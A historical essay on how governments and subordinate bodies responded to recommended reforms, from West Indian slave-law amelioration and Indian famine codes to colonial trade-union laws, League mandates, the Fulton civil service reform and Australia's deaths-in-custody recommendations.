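| Grenada | Slave evidence; families kept together | |
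| Jamaica | Right to receive bequests | Slave evidence refused, 23 votes to 13 |
| St Kitts | Slave evidence; families kept together | Right to buy freedom admitted "to a certain extent" |
| St Vincent | Slave evidence; whip abolished | Other measures left out or only partly enforced |
| Tobago | Families kept together; property protected; market moved from Sunday to Thursday | Slave evidence only for murder and mayhem; master's limit cut from 39 lashes to 20 |

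The assemblies' first replies did not reliably predict what they later did. In 1824 Bathurst thought Grenada, St Vincent and St Kitts well disposed, and Dominica, Tobago, Barbados and Jamaica much less so. In 1826 he named Grenada, St Vincent and Dominica as the only colonies whose assemblies had done more than very little. St Vincent's assembly had told him that an act passed two years before the circulars already contained every measure he wanted. Bathurst compared the act with his measures and found gaps, but he praised the assembly for acting unprompted. Barbados's assembly had seemed willing until its members decided that agreeing to the whole list would commit them to a plan for emancipation.

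Money and control explain fairly well which reforms the assemblies accepted and which they resisted. They were most willing to accept religious instruction, legal protection for property that slaves already held by custom, and rules on punishment loose enough to allow whipping. They resisted the right to buy freedom, which would let workers leave. Ellenborough thought even spending on clergy was good policy for a slaveholder, since instruction might make slaves more submissive and would calm critics in Britain.

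Several other reforms depended on allowing slaves to testify in court. Legal limits on whipping meant little if the only witnesses were slaves whose evidence was barred. Robert Peel, the home secretary, singled out slave evidence as the reform for which Parliament could not wait much longer. It was also the reform on which Jamaica's assembly most clearly showed bad faith. Canning said that Jamaican courts had recently put rebels to death on the unsworn evidence of slaves, while the assembly would not let slaves testify against whites.

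Canning's next step was to have the governors' officers introduce a bill covering the whole Order in every assembly, so that members would have to openly accept, amend or reject it. He asked for one more session. Buxton read the House an old speech in which Canning had warned it never to trust slave masters to legislate on slavery. Canning replied that it was hard to hold a man to what he had said when young.

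In the Lords, Ellenborough compared the policy to threatening a man who is beating his horse, coming back two or three years later to find him still at it, and threatening him again. Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, still refused to say what the government would do if the assemblies said no. Most of the bills failed. Late in 1826 Jamaica passed a new slave code that admitted some slave evidence but restricted missionaries, and the British government disallowed it.

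### Binding law in the crown colonies

In Trinidad, all of the measures became law or a legal commitment at once. This was a large advantage over the colonies with assemblies, but the Order still relied on planters and their neighbours to report violations.

A plantation manager who gave a man forty lashes had to write the punishment in a record book within two days, so the evidence against him was his own entry. The law required a free person to watch, but that person could be one of the estate's own staff. Other slaves could testify only if a clergyman had certified that they understood an oath, and one member of Parliament objected to this limit in May 1826 (Hansard). The books went to the district commandant, who was usually a planter himself. The Order made him an assistant to the protector of slaves, the official who was to act for slaves in court. The Order barred the protector from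 owning a plantation or field slaves, but the clause appointing commandants contained no such ban.

The government also kept slaves from learning about part of the law that protected them. Bathurst feared disorder, so he told the Lords that the government would, for some time, take care to prevent slaves from learning that the flogging of women had ended. A woman who did not know that flogging her was illegal could hardly complain of it.

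Lord Redesdale told the Lords in 1826 that the system was working extremely well in Trinidad. He gave no figures, and events in other crown colonies are a reason to treat his claim with caution. Planters in Demerara and Berbice fought enslaved people's right to buy their freedom as far as the Privy Council. Canning said that the government had enforced the regulations in Mauritius, a crown colony in the Indian Ocean, by publishing them. When London sent the abolitionist lawyer John Jeremie to Mauritius in 1832 as chief law officer, the colonists shut their businesses, the judges refused to install him, and the governor sent him home within weeks.

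An honest governor with legal authority could face the same problem. In 1817 Governor Maxwell of Dominica reported that owners were making people, including two girls of twelve, work in iron collars and chains after severe whippings. In response, the island's grand jury formally complained of his "improper interference" between master and slave. Ellenborough rightly concluded that no good system could work until the colonies had courts independent of the masters.

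### From the 1831 Order to abolition

A new government tried again in November 1831 with a longer Order for the crown colonies, which limited the working day and strengthened the protectors' powers to inspect estates. It offered tax relief to any colony with an assembly that adopted the whole Order unchanged. This avoided a problem Ellenborough had found with Bathurst's idea of using the sugar duties, which was that higher duties would punish cooperative islands along with defiant ones. The offer also left no room for Ellis's modifications of detail, and the assemblies refused it.

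In August 1833 Parliament passed the Abolition Act. Some evidence supports reading the Act as Canning's threat carried out. Ministers had said for ten years that they would turn to Parliament if the assemblies defied them, and after each failure they tried a firmer measure, moving from the circular to the model Order, the bills and the offer of money. By 1833 nobody could plausibly claim that the assemblies would end slavery if Parliament gave them more time.

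But the failure of the guidance can't by itself explain when Parliament abolished slavery, because the assemblies had defied London since 1823 and Parliament had let them. It also doesn't explain why Parliament abolished slavery rather than imposing better treatment, as Canning had threatened. Abolition applied to the crown colony of Trinidad, where the reforms had been binding for nine years, as well as to Jamaica, where the assembly had refused them. If it had been a penalty for ignoring advice, the crown colonies should have been exempt.

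Risings by enslaved people affected reform, though not always in the same direction. The Barbados revolt of 1816 helped to stall the registry bill. In August 1823 thousands rose in Demerara, many believing that London had granted them rights which their masters were hiding. Canning said that Demerara would otherwise have been the first colony to receive the new law. The rising therefore delayed reform there, and it gave planters everywhere an argument against discussing slavery at all.

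The Jamaican rising that began in December 1831 had the opposite effect. Tens of thousands took part, and courts executed more than 300 people. White mobs wrecked mission chapels, and missionaries told people in Britain what had happened. By then waiting looked more dangerous than acting, as Buxton had argued in 1823.

British politics had changed by 1833. Abolitionists had given up on gradual reform around 1830 and were demanding immediate emancipation. The Reform Act of 1832 removed many of the small boroughs where West India proprietors had bought seats, and in the election that followed, campaigners pressed candidates to pledge support for abolition. Petitions in 1833 carried more than a million signatures. These changes, together with the Jamaican rising, probably explain why Parliament acted in 1833 and why it went so far. The assemblies' record played a narrower part by discrediting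 the main alternative, which was to leave reform to the assemblies. Campaigners had cited that record for years, and the London petition of 1826 complained that the colonies had almost wholly frustrated the government's efforts.

The planters did not obviously lose by resisting reform. In 1826 Canning ruled out any compensation beyond the appraised price of slaves who bought their freedom. In 1833 Parliament gave the owners £20 million and forced most of the freed people to keep working for them as "apprentices" for up to six years. An assembly that had carried out every measure in 1824 would have received no better terms.

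The Act also dealt with the weakness Ellenborough had identified. Parliament created special magistrates, paid by the Crown, to judge disputes between apprentices and their former owners in place of the local planter magistrates. It also withheld each colony's compensation until the colony passed satisfactory laws to carry out the Act. The assemblies passed these laws quickly, after ten years of refusing advice.

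## Colonial commissions, circulars and international supervision, 1880 to 1945

In 1833 Parliament withheld the slaveholders' compensation until the West Indian assemblies passed the laws it wanted. Later British officials often had less to bargain with. The Government of India gave its provinces a code for famine relief, and the Colonial Office asked the colonies to legalise trade unions. After the First World War, two bodies in Geneva examined how the imperial powers ruled but could not make them change. In 1940 Parliament tied funding to the trade union advice, so it is possible to compare what colonies did before and after.

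### The famine codes

The Indian famine of 1876 to 1878 killed more than five million people. The Government of India, the central British administration, set up a commission to work out what officials should do in the next famine, and it reported in 1880. According to *Famine Relief and Popular Action*, the commission believed that people starved because they had no wages to buy food, and not necessarily because there was no food to buy. When the rains failed, farm labourers lost their work. Merchants would bring grain from other regions, but only to people who could pay. On this view, the state should supply wages and leave the grain to the merchants.

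The Government of India issued a model code in 1883, and each province adopted its own version. The codes were instructions to officials rather than statutes, and a starving villager could not take a province to court for ignoring one. The procedure ran roughly as follows:

1. District officers watch for warning signs, such as failed rains, rising prices and people leaving their villages.
2. Where they suspect famine, they open test works, such as road building, which demand a full day's labour for a subsistence wage. Few people will come if they have any better choice, so the size of the crowd measures the distress.
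3. If the crowds are large, the provincial government declares famine in the district.
4. The province then has to offer work to everyone who can do it, at a wage that rises with the local price of grain, and free relief to those who can't work. It lends money to cultivators, and its officers send in frequent reports. In a severe famine it appoints a Famine Commissioner with almost unlimited powers over relief.

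The test works gave officials a measurement that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the harvest. But the provincial government still made the declaration, so it decided when it would have to find the staff and much of the money for relief.

Provinces used the codes to declare famine over large areas in 1896–97 and 1899–1900, and in the summer of 1900 more than six million people were receiving relief. Both famines still killed huge numbers of people. Zurbrigg, in *Relief of 'established' famine, 1880–1900*, finds major gaps in the relief policy of 1880 and in how officials applied it, and thinks the 1883 code was too limited to prevent mass deaths in famines of that size.

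Some of those limits were deliberate, because officials feared supporting people who could have managed without help. Under one working rule, they were to be suspicious when the number of people on free relief exceeded a third of the number on the works, and when village relief reached more than 3% of the population. A district could therefore look wasteful simply because it was feeding many sick and elderly people.

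India then had no great famine for over forty years. The Famine Inquiry Commission's *Report on Bengal*, published in 1945, credits the codes with preventing deaths from starvation in the smaller famines of that period. In the Hissar famine of 1940, for example, wheat stayed plentiful and never cost more than in the rest of India, so a relief wage bought enough to eat. The codes probably deserve some credit, but the famines were also smaller and the railways better than in the 1870s.

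### Why Bengal did not declare famine in 1943

By 1943 an elected ministry controlled famine relief in Bengal. The winter rice harvest had been poor and Japan had cut off imports from Burma. The price of rice rose to five or six times its normal level, but the ministry never declared famine. The Famine Inquiry Commission estimated that between one and two million people died, and later estimates run to about three million.

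District officers reported growing distress from the first months of the year. On 11 June the provincial government asked them for details of what they needed. Their replies arrived in mid-July and described a grave situation, but the government cut relief allotments that month because it had heard that farm work was picking up. It ordered a general relief effort on 20 August and appointed a Relief Commissioner on 26 September, but gave him no control over food supplies. The Famine Inquiry Commission concluded that these measures should have been taken at least three months earlier. The August order would then have come by late May, before the famine had reached most of rural Bengal.

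The Bengal government gave the inquiry two reasons for not declaring famine. Until June it had been trying to calm fears of a shortage, and a declaration would have contradicted its own publicity. After June, it said, the conditions the code assumed did not exist. The code relied on merchants to bring in rice once people had money, but in 1943 supplies were "neither adequate nor free to move". More loans and wages might only have raised prices, and the government could not open large relief works without food for the workers. In a letter to the viceroy that autumn, Thomas Rutherford, the acting governor, wrote more bluntly that Bengal had not applied the code because it lacked the food for the prescribed ration.

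The second reason had a good deal of truth in it. Officials in the Chittagong district opened test works in April and found that wages alone could not prevent famine, because people needed rice. Much of Bengal is also under water in the rainy season, which makes road building and other relief works nearly impossible. The Commission accepted both points, but they are arguments against paying people in cash. A declaration would also have brought in a Famine Commissioner, who would presumably have controlled the food sent to the districts. District officers would have had to report regularly, and other provinces might have realised sooner how badly Bengal needed their grain.

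The first reason is much harder to defend. The code required officials to look for famine early, but the publicity policy barred them from announcing one. The Commission called the policy misguided and thought the government should have warned people.

Bengal had also lost the measure of distress that test works were meant to provide. Some provinces kept test works separate from full relief works, but in practice Bengal did not. On many of its works in 1943, nobody set the labourers a measured task and supervision was lax. When the work is easy, high attendance may show only that people want the wage.

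Relief could start without a declaration. In May 1943 a junior official in Chittagong opened the province's first free kitchens. The district bought or requisitioned rice locally and later brought in more from Assam. Deaths there peaked in July and August. In neighbouring Tipperah, where the kitchens ran short of food, deaths did not peak until December, when they were 272% above the usual number. The Commission attributed the difference to relief, and that seems right, although the famine also started a few weeks later in Tipperah. If rice supply explains most of the difference, a declaration would have saved lives mainly by getting rice to the districts sooner.

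Delhi had supported the reassuring publicity, so Bengal was not defying the central government. In a January 1943 letter quoted in *Revisiting the Bengal Famine of 1943-44*, the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, described telling Bengal's chief minister to send more rice to Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short". The pressure for a famine declaration came from the opposition in Bengal, which accused ministers of hiding the shortage behind talk of hoarders, as History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* recounts. The Commission reported to the central government, so its criticism of provincial politicians should be read with some caution, though it also criticised Delhi's delays.

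Bengal's ministers also had to feed Calcutta's workers. Of the 206,000 tons of food that the provincial government handled in Calcutta during 1943, 141,000 stayed in the city, where war industries and other large employers supplied their workers with cheap rice. Most of the Commission thought that sending more of this food to the countryside would have helped little, because Calcutta's buyers would have bid up the price of rural rice. Two members disagreed. One of them, Manilal Nanavati, wrote that nobody in Greater Calcutta's own population starved, and argued that the government had let the city's needs, particularly those of big business, outweigh the lives of the rural poor.

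### The trade union circular of 1930

In a September 1930 circular, the colonial secretary, Lord Passfield, asked colonial governments to pass laws that legalised trade unions and provided for their registration. Passfield was the Labour politician Sidney Webb, who had written a standard history of British trade unionism before his peerage. He warned that without guidance, new unions might come under the control of "disaffected persons", so governments had a duty to "smooth the passage of such organizations as they emerge into constitutional channels" (Roberts 2023, *Labor Control, Resistance, and the Advent of 'Development'*).

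A colony's freedom to refuse guidance depended on its constitution. In most of Africa the governor's officials could carry a bill through the local legislature. Barbados, Bermuda and the Bahamas still had elected assemblies like those that had resisted the 1823 reforms. Ceylon gained an elected legislature with its own ministers in 1931.

Tanganyika passed a trade union ordinance in 1932. Employers objected, and one member of the legislature compared the measure to giving a child a loaded automatic weapon. The official in charge of native affairs replied that the aim was to regulate unions if they formed, not to encourage them. Registration was optional for unions in England, but in Tanganyika failing to register was a crime, every member was liable, and officials had wide discretion to refuse registration. Any count of the colonies that followed Passfield's advice would still have to include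 Tanganyika, because Passfield could reasonably have regarded this law as what he had asked for.

The governor of Trinidad and Tobago assented to the *Trade Unions Ordinance, 1932* (1932) in July of that year. Kenya passed a law in 1937, Barbados had one by 1940, and the Straits Settlements, which included Singapore, followed in 1940. Jamaica's law does not count as a response to the circular because it dates from 1919, according to Hansard (1938). That leaves five laws passed between the circular and the Colonial Development and Welfare Act of 1940, in a colonial empire of some fifty territories. The true number was higher, since eleven territories on a government list of 1943 had union laws of some kind, and some of those laws certainly dated from the 1930s.

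Legalising unions did not by itself produce many. George Hall, a junior minister at the Colonial Office, said in August 1940 that three years earlier most colonies had practically no unions, although their laws permitted them. Nearly 200 unions had registered since then, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Policy of Progress* (1940). Trinidad had 16 by May 1939 (Hansard, 1939), seven years after its trade union ordinance and two years after a wave of strikes and riots.

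Strikes and protests spread through the West Indies and parts of Africa from 1934 to 1939, and they are the obvious alternative to the Colonial Office's circulars as an explanation for what the colonies did. The Office sent a second circular in the summer of 1937, this time asking for minimum wages, compensation for injured workers, labour departments and union laws. A year later the colonial secretary, Malcolm MacDonald, admitted that the replies were still incomplete (Hansard 1938). But Roberts reports that colonies created 27 labour departments or full-time labour posts between the late 1930s and 1940, a much larger response than the first circular seems to have received.

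Some colonies still resisted London's wishes. Barbados's lower house passed a bill that allowed peaceful picketing in the same terms as British law, but the upper house deleted the clause (Hansard, *Barbados Trade Union Bill*). The Straits Settlements also left picketing out (Hansard 1940). In June 1940 Arthur Creech Jones, a Labour member of Parliament, complained that colonial governments knew perfectly well what the Colonial Office wanted and had still weakened their union laws (Hansard 1940). He wanted Parliament to withhold grants from them.

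### Aid with a condition attached

The Colonial Development and Welfare Act offered the colonies up to £5 million a year. Creech Jones had proposed that there should be "no embargo upon the establishment of effective trade unions" in a colony receiving money. The final version in Hansard (1940) was narrower. Before approving a grant for works, the colonial secretary had to satisfy himself that the colony's law provided "reasonable facilities for the establishment and activities of trade unions". A colony with such a law could meet this test regardless of how its police treated union organisers.

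The Colonial Office took until July 1941 to tell the colonies which provisions they needed. Hansard (1943) identifies them by section number in older British Acts. Together they stopped courts from treating a union as unlawful because it restrained trade, treating a strike as a conspiracy, or awarding damages against a union. The list left out section 2 of the Trade Disputes Act 1906, which allowed peaceful picketing. Barbados could therefore meet the condition without restoring the clause its upper house had deleted.

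Enforcement was lenient at first. Hansard (1943) reports that the colonial secretary, Oliver Stanley, told the Commons in April 1943 that he was allowing an "interim period" in which he would not automatically hold up schemes. A month later he published a list of the territories whose laws fell short, 17 of them excluding those under Japanese occupation. Hansard (1946) names the territories that were still not benefiting from grants three years later because of their union laws.

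| Position in May 1943 | Territories | Still outside in April 1946 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No trade union law | Bermuda, Gibraltar, Palestine, Somaliland, Tonga, Trans-Jordan | Bermuda, Gibraltar, Palestine |
| A law that fell short | Bahamas, British Guiana, Ceylon, Dominica, Fiji, Grenada, Malta, Mauritius, Nyasaland, Seychelles, Uganda | Bahamas, Ceylon |

The second row is the better evidence. Nine of the eleven territories with inadequate laws had come off the list within three years. Three territories also disappeared from the first row, but not necessarily because they had legislated. Trans-Jordan, for example, was about to become independent, and the minister may have counted Tonga with the Pacific territories that had been partly occupied.

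The condition had no force over a colony that did not want the money. Bermuda and Ceylon told London that they would not apply. The Bahamas took part only in general West Indian schemes, which the condition did not cover because they involved no works. All three had elected legislatures that the Colonial Office could not simply instruct. In 1939 Bermuda reported that a union bill was ready for its executive council (Hansard, 1939), but four years later it still had no law. Gibraltar and Palestine were preparing legislation in 1943 and had still not enacted it in 1946, though they planned to do so soon.

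The unrest of the 1930s explains part of this pattern. Roberts describes significant unrest in fifteen territories under the Colonial Office. Only three of them (British Guiana, Mauritius and Palestine) were on Stanley's list in 1943, so the other twelve had adequate laws by then. The other fourteen territories on the list had been quieter. The comparison is rough, since some quiet colonies also had adequate laws, but it suggests that governments that had faced strikes were more willing to legislate.

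The strikes also helped to bring about the grants of 1940, so the two can't be treated as separate causes. The government sent a royal commission to the West Indies in 1938 because of the disturbances there, and the Act followed from its work. MacDonald traced the unrest across the empire to very low living standards, and officials worried about foreign criticism of how Britain suppressed it.

They probably did matter for the colonies that acted last. Nine colonies amended their laws between 1943 and 1946, and seven of them had no major unrest in Roberts's account of the 1930s. Two of those seven, Fiji and Uganda, had serious strikes during the war. The other five were small or poor territories with a strong interest in grants and no obvious other reason to hurry. In Kenya, either unrest or grants could explain the change. London asked Kenya in June 1939 to protect unions from being sued,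 shortly before a general strike in Mombasa. The Kenyan legislature was considering the amending bill in 1941, after both the strike and the Act (Hansard, 1941).

### The Permanent Mandates Commission

After the First World War, the victors divided Germany's colonies and several Ottoman provinces among themselves as mandates, territories they would govern under the supervision of the League of Nations. The League's Permanent Mandates Commission, which first met in 1921, read an annual report from each governing power and questioned an official from that government about it. The Commission advised the League's Council and published most of its proceedings, but it could not issue orders or inspect a territory. Inhabitants could petition it only in writing and through the government they were complaining about. Its members served as individual experts, and most came from countries without mandates,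 but Britain, France and Japan held both mandates and permanent seats on the Council it advised.

The Commission's first serious test came from South West Africa, now Namibia, which South Africa governed. The Bondelswarts, a Nama people in the far south, lived by herding and hunting and needed dogs for both. The administration taxed dogs heavily, which pushed the Bondelswarts towards paid work on white farms. In May 1922, after a dispute over the arrest of one of their leaders, Abraham Morris, the administrator led about 400 armed men against them and called in two aircraft, which bombed people sheltering with their livestock. More than a hundred Bondelswarts died, including women and children.

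Haiti's delegate, Dantès Bellegarde, denounced the killings to the League's Assembly that September, and the Assembly asked for an investigation. The Mandates Commission took up the case in 1923. It had South Africa's reports and a South African official to question, but could not hear from any of the Bondelswarts. Its members criticised the administration but did not agree on a single verdict. The chairman, the Italian Alberto Theodoli, added a harsher statement accusing the administration of putting the settlers' interests first. The Council imposed no penalty, and South Africa kept the mandate.

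Publicity may have made the administration more careful about killing people. In 1925 it sent troops and aircraft against another community that was resisting its authority, the Rehoboth Basters. This time it surrounded the town and arrested hundreds of people, and no one died. South Africa had good reason to avoid a second hearing in Geneva. But the Basters also surrendered, so we cannot tell what the troops would have done if the Basters had fought.

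In *The Guardians* (2015), a history of the mandates system, Susan Pedersen finds that international oversight did not generally make mandated territories better governed than ordinary colonies. The comparison is sound because neighbouring colonies under the same powers show roughly how those powers governed without League oversight. Pedersen thinks the system changed what governments had to say in public, because they had to explain their rule to an audience that included petitioners, humanitarian groups and, from 1926, Germany as a member of the League. This made it harder to claim a mandate as a possession. When South Africa asserted sovereignty over South West Africa in the later 1920s, the Commission objected and the Council eventually backed the Commission, but South Africa went on governing the territory much as before.

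Scrutiny could also give a power a reason to grant formal independence while keeping what it wanted. Britain supported Iraq's independence in 1932, which ended the Commission's oversight there, and kept its air bases by treaty. The Commission had been asking for better administration, but on Pedersen's account one of the system's real effects was to make formal independence a more attractive alternative to rule under supervision.

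### Labour conventions with colonial exceptions

The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, drafted conventions that bound the states that ratified them. Article 421 of the Treaty of Versailles obliged those states to apply the conventions to their colonies as well, but a state could exclude a colony if local conditions made a convention "inapplicable", or modify the convention as needed to suit the colony. The state had to notify the organisation of what it had done, but it judged the local conditions itself. A government could therefore ratify a convention on working hours, declare it inapplicable to every colony it had, and still comply fully. These exceptions were part of the organisation's founding rules, whereas a modern treaty reservation is usually added by the state itself.

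The Forced Labour Convention of 1930 had to cover the colonies, because forced labour was mainly a colonial practice. Colonial governments made people build roads, carry loads and grow crops under threat of punishment. The convention defined forced labour as work exacted "under the menace of any penalty" for which a person had not volunteered, and it required states to suppress it "within the shortest possible period". A state that wanted to use the colonial exceptions had to attach a declaration to its ratification. The declaration had to list the territories where the state would apply the convention in full, those where it would apply it with modifications, with details of each, and those where it had not yet decided.

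The declaration was an improvement, because outsiders could at least see which colonies a government had exempted. But even without an exemption, states could go on using forced labour, because the convention allowed it for public purposes, as an exceptional measure, during a transitional period of no fixed length. They could generally call up only able-bodied men between 18 and 45, for at most 60 days a year, and had to pay them. The convention's definition of forced labour also excluded compulsory military service and work in wartime emergencies. During the Second World War, Britain, which had ratified the convention in 1931, conscripted Africans for the tin mines of Nigeria and for private estates in Kenya and Tanganyika.

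According to Roberts, the later ratifications before the war were by the Netherlands in 1933, Italy in 1934 and France in 1937. He credits the organisation with some progress on labour law in West and East Africa, but argues that it accepted lower standards for colonial workers from the start. Practice also departed from the law even where the law was clear. Nigeria had banned the stocks and flogging by 1932, after pressure from London and from reformers, but local officials and employers largely continued to use them.

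France had some of the strongest reasons to delay, because its West African administration depended on compulsory labour for roads and railways and sent some army conscripts to public works instead of barracks. It kept using forced labour for nearly a decade after ratifying the convention. In 1946, an assembly in Paris that now included elected African deputies outlawed the practice.

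## Administrative commissions since 1966: reforms carried out by the bodies under review

Colonial governors and assemblies could stall London partly because it was far away. When Harold Wilson, Britain's Labour prime minister in the 1960s, set out to reform the civil service, its senior officials worked a few minutes' walk from his office and had a duty to carry out ministers' decisions. But only they knew the service well enough to reorganise it, so they ran a reform that would change their own jobs.

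### What the Fulton Committee proposed

In February 1966 Wilson appointed a committee of twelve under Lord Fulton, a university vice-chancellor, to examine how the civil service recruited, trained and managed its staff. Its members included two permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments, and a senior government scientist. According to *The 1964-70 Labour Governments and Whitehall Reform* (Theakston, 2004), ministers hoped these appointments would make the proposals easier for the service to accept. Wilson did not let the committee examine relations between ministers and officials or the division of work among departments.

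The Fulton Committee's *The Civil Service* (1968) concluded that the service still ran on nineteenth-century ideas. "Generalists" held the best posts and rarely stayed in one for more than two or three years. Scientists and engineers worked in separate hierarchies with little access to policy. The service also divided its staff into 47 general classes and more than 1,400 departmental ones. Each class had its own pay and career ladder, and anyone who wanted a different kind of work usually had to change classes.

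The committee made 158 recommendations, of which three were central:

1. A new Civil Service Department, under the prime minister, would take over the management of staff from the Treasury.
2. A Civil Service College would teach administration and management.
3. A single ladder of about twenty grades would replace all the classes. Managers would grade each post by studying what the job required, then appoint the best person for it.

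The third proposal was to merge the higher and lower classes within each occupation and to remove the barriers between occupations, so that an engineer could compete for an administrator's post. The Treasury had itself recommended merging the three main office classes, Administrative, Executive and Clerical. Removing the barriers between occupations threatened the generalists and went well beyond what the Treasury had offered.

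The committee also suggested that, after it disbanded, the government report to Parliament every year for five years, or appoint a small committee at the end of that period to review progress. Five of the twelve members, including both permanent secretaries, hoped there would be no second committee. They pointed out that the service had already been through two years of uncertainty and that a new committee was unlikely to confine itself to implementation.

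### Wilson's acceptance and the officials' follow-up

When the Cabinet first discussed the report, on 20 June 1968, only two ministers supported Wilson. Roy Jenkins, the chancellor, argued for delay. He was furious that Wilson had not consulted him about taking the civil service away from the Treasury. William Armstrong, the Treasury official who was about to become Head of the Civil Service, warned that the government might look ridiculous if it shelved the report. Wilson got his way at a second meeting.

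Hansard (1968) records that on 26 June he told the Commons the government accepted the main recommendations. He accepted the new department outright, the college within limits on public spending, and the abolition of classes on the committee's timetable, though he would first consult the staff unions so that officials could prepare "a practicable system". Decisions on the remaining recommendations would follow "in due course". In November Robert Sheldon, a member of Parliament who had served on the committee, asked which recommendations the government had accepted and rejected. The minister's answer in Hansard (1968) began with the same three acceptances.

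Armstrong took charge of the new department and therefore of the reform. He had already told Wilson's private secretary in May that a single grading structure was unrealistic and unworkable. Officials and unions worked out the changes in the National Whitley Council, the body through which the service consulted its staff. According to Hansard, when Sheldon asked Wilson about progress, Wilson referred him to a report by a joint committee of the same council, so the people negotiating the reform were also describing its progress to Parliament.

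| Proposal | Government's response | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Service Department | Accepted | Opened in November 1968 |
| Civil Service College | Accepted, subject to spending limits | Opened in summer 1970 |
| Merger of the three main office classes | Accepted as part of abolishing classes | Completed at the end of 1970 |
| Single grading structure for everyone | Accepted, subject to consultation | Common grades only for the top 700 to 800 officials |
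| Preference for graduates with relevant degrees | Vetoed by Wilson | Not adopted |
| Transfer of some work to separate bodies | Review announced | Very little by 1970 |

Three of the six proposals in the table became institutions or structures within about two and a half years, but the committee's influence is less clear. Wilson had wanted a staff college since 1965, and the Treasury had proposed the merger before Fulton reported. The new department and the single grading structure were better tests of Fulton's influence, and only the department was established in full.

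### Did officials hollow out the reform?

Peter Kellner and Norman Crowther-Hunt argued in *The Civil Servants* (1980) that senior officials had smothered the Fulton reforms. Crowther-Hunt was well informed but hardly neutral, since as Norman Hunt he had been among the committee's most influential members and had helped draft its report. He thought the limits on the inquiry had allowed officials to object later that its proposals ignored the wider structure of government. Armstrong did later argue that an inquiry into that structure should have come first, but Wilson had been just as opposed as his officials to letting outsiders review it.

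The charge is most convincing on grading. Armstrong disliked the central proposal before the Cabinet accepted it, and he then controlled the staff who designed its replacement. The two largest unions, which represented executive and clerical staff, worked with senior administrators to keep specialists from competing for their members' jobs. In 1969 and 1970, Hunt and Michael Halls, Wilson's private secretary, warned that the department was diluting the proposals.

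Cost and complexity were serious objections too. Fulton's plan required officials to evaluate and regrade jobs across a service of 459,000 people, and Theakston thinks officials were right that this would take a long time. He also finds that many of the detailed proposals were vague or endorsed changes already under way, particularly in training. Armstrong accepted that the classes needed simplifying and treated the report as an opening for reform, although he refused to follow it word for word. The result might have been much the same whether officials thought the plan unworkable or were protecting their colleagues.

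Cost explains less about the barriers between occupations. Even a slow regrading would have allowed more posts to be opened to specialists as they fell vacant, but senior administrators and the large unions both stood to lose from this.

Wilson, rather than officials, rejected the committee majority's proposal that the service give more weight to relevant degrees when recruiting. In New Statesman, someone who had worked for the committee recalled that Wilson welcomed the whole report, then dropped this proposal after a visit from the vice-chancellors of the ancient universities. The archives fit that account poorly, because Theakston traces Wilson's veto to a letter of 23 May 1968, a month before the report was published. The New Statesman writer also claimed that nothing was done until after the 1974 election, but that can't be right, since Hansard (1971) records both the college and the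 merger of classes.

I find ministers' loss of interest the most persuasive of the replies.

Officials controlled the outcome of the reform largely because nobody above them kept checking it. Wilson had the authority to overrule Armstrong, and Hunt and Halls had told Downing Street what was happening, but Theakston sees no sign that Wilson paid much attention. He followed the reform closely for about a year and then turned to other problems. John Garrett, a management consultant who later entered Parliament, also blamed ministers' neglect more than officials' resistance.

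### The Commons looks again in 1977

By the mid-1970s most observers thought that little of substance had changed and that the college was a disappointment, according to the abstract of *Training in the civil service*. A sub-committee of the Commons Expenditure Committee began a new inquiry in May 1976, held 43 meetings and made 54 recommendations. It wanted to extend common grades down to the rank of principal and to move part of the Civil Service Department back to the Treasury. The move would have partly undone the Fulton proposal that the government had carried out most fully. Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the department in 1981.

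The government took eight months to reply, and the Commons did not debate the reply until early 1979, after nearly a third of its members had signed a motion asking for debating time. Charles Morris, the minister responsible, told the House that the government had accepted nearly two-thirds of the recommendations, rejected 11, and noted or postponed another 11 (Hansard). By those figures, it had accepted 32 of the 54 recommendations, or 59%.

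Michael English, the sub-committee's chairman, disputed what Morris meant by acceptance. The sub-committee had asked for outsiders to form a majority of the Civil Service Commission, which oversaw recruitment. The government agreed to make two of the six members outsiders. English asked whether this was an acceptance or a rejection, since Morris had no category for a compromise.

He also noticed that the government had readily accepted the recommendations on pay and pensions but had turned down an efficiency commission and any revision of the laws on public audit. English said the service employed hardly any more accountants than it had when Fulton reported. Yet Morris had told the House earlier in the debate that the government had accepted most of the recommendations on efficiency, "sometimes with qualifications". The two men were counting different things, so comparing their totals could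 not settle the argument.

Later governments stopped offering totals. In 1980 a minister said that the civil service had implemented many of Fulton's recommendations "in full or in part" (Hansard, 1980). A year later another member asked for a table showing what had happened to each of the 54 recommendations from 1977. The minister declined, saying that the issues had "evolved and widened" and that a classification would be misleading (Hansard, 1981). His objection was reasonable for reforms that overlap, but his refusal left the government as the only judge of its own record.

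### Aboriginal deaths in custody

Australia eventually produced a full count of the reforms carried out, 27 years after they were recommended. The Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody investigated 99 deaths in prisons, police cells and youth detention between 1980 and 1989. It reported in 1991 that Aboriginal people in custody were no more likely to die than other detainees, but that the authorities locked them up at a vastly higher rate. Many of its 339 recommendations therefore aimed to keep people out of custody through better housing, schooling and health care, and changes to policing. Others were more specific, such as removing fittings from which prisoners could hang themselves.

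The federal, state and territory governments ran the police, prisons and services that had to change, and they published their responses in 1992. They supported most of the recommendations, attached qualifications to some, supported others only in principle and seldom rejected one outright. Because responsibility was divided among them, one government could act on a recommendation while another did nothing.

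In 2018 Deloitte Access Economics, a consultancy working for the federal government, reviewed what governments had done. It judged that they had fully implemented 64% of the recommendations, mostly implemented 14%, partly implemented 16% and not implemented 6%. The headline figure of 78% combined the fully and mostly implemented recommendations.

More than thirty researchers and practitioners objected to the method in a joint response published by the Australian National University that year. They argued that Deloitte had relied largely on governments' own accounts, had counted policies and programmes as implementation without establishing whether they worked, and had not properly consulted Aboriginal organisations. Deloitte could fairly reply that it was asked to report on the status of the recommendations, not their results. But a government can still look good under this method if it announces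 a programme and later lets it decline.

Victoria took 32 years to carry out one of the commission's specific recommendations, that governments stop treating public drunkenness as a crime. The commission recommended this because police were locking up many Aboriginal people only for being drunk in public. In December 2017, when it was still an offence in Victoria, police there arrested Tanya Day, a Yorta Yorta woman, for being drunk on a train, and she died after hitting her head in a cell. Her family campaigned for a change in the law, and Victoria abolished the offence in November 2023.

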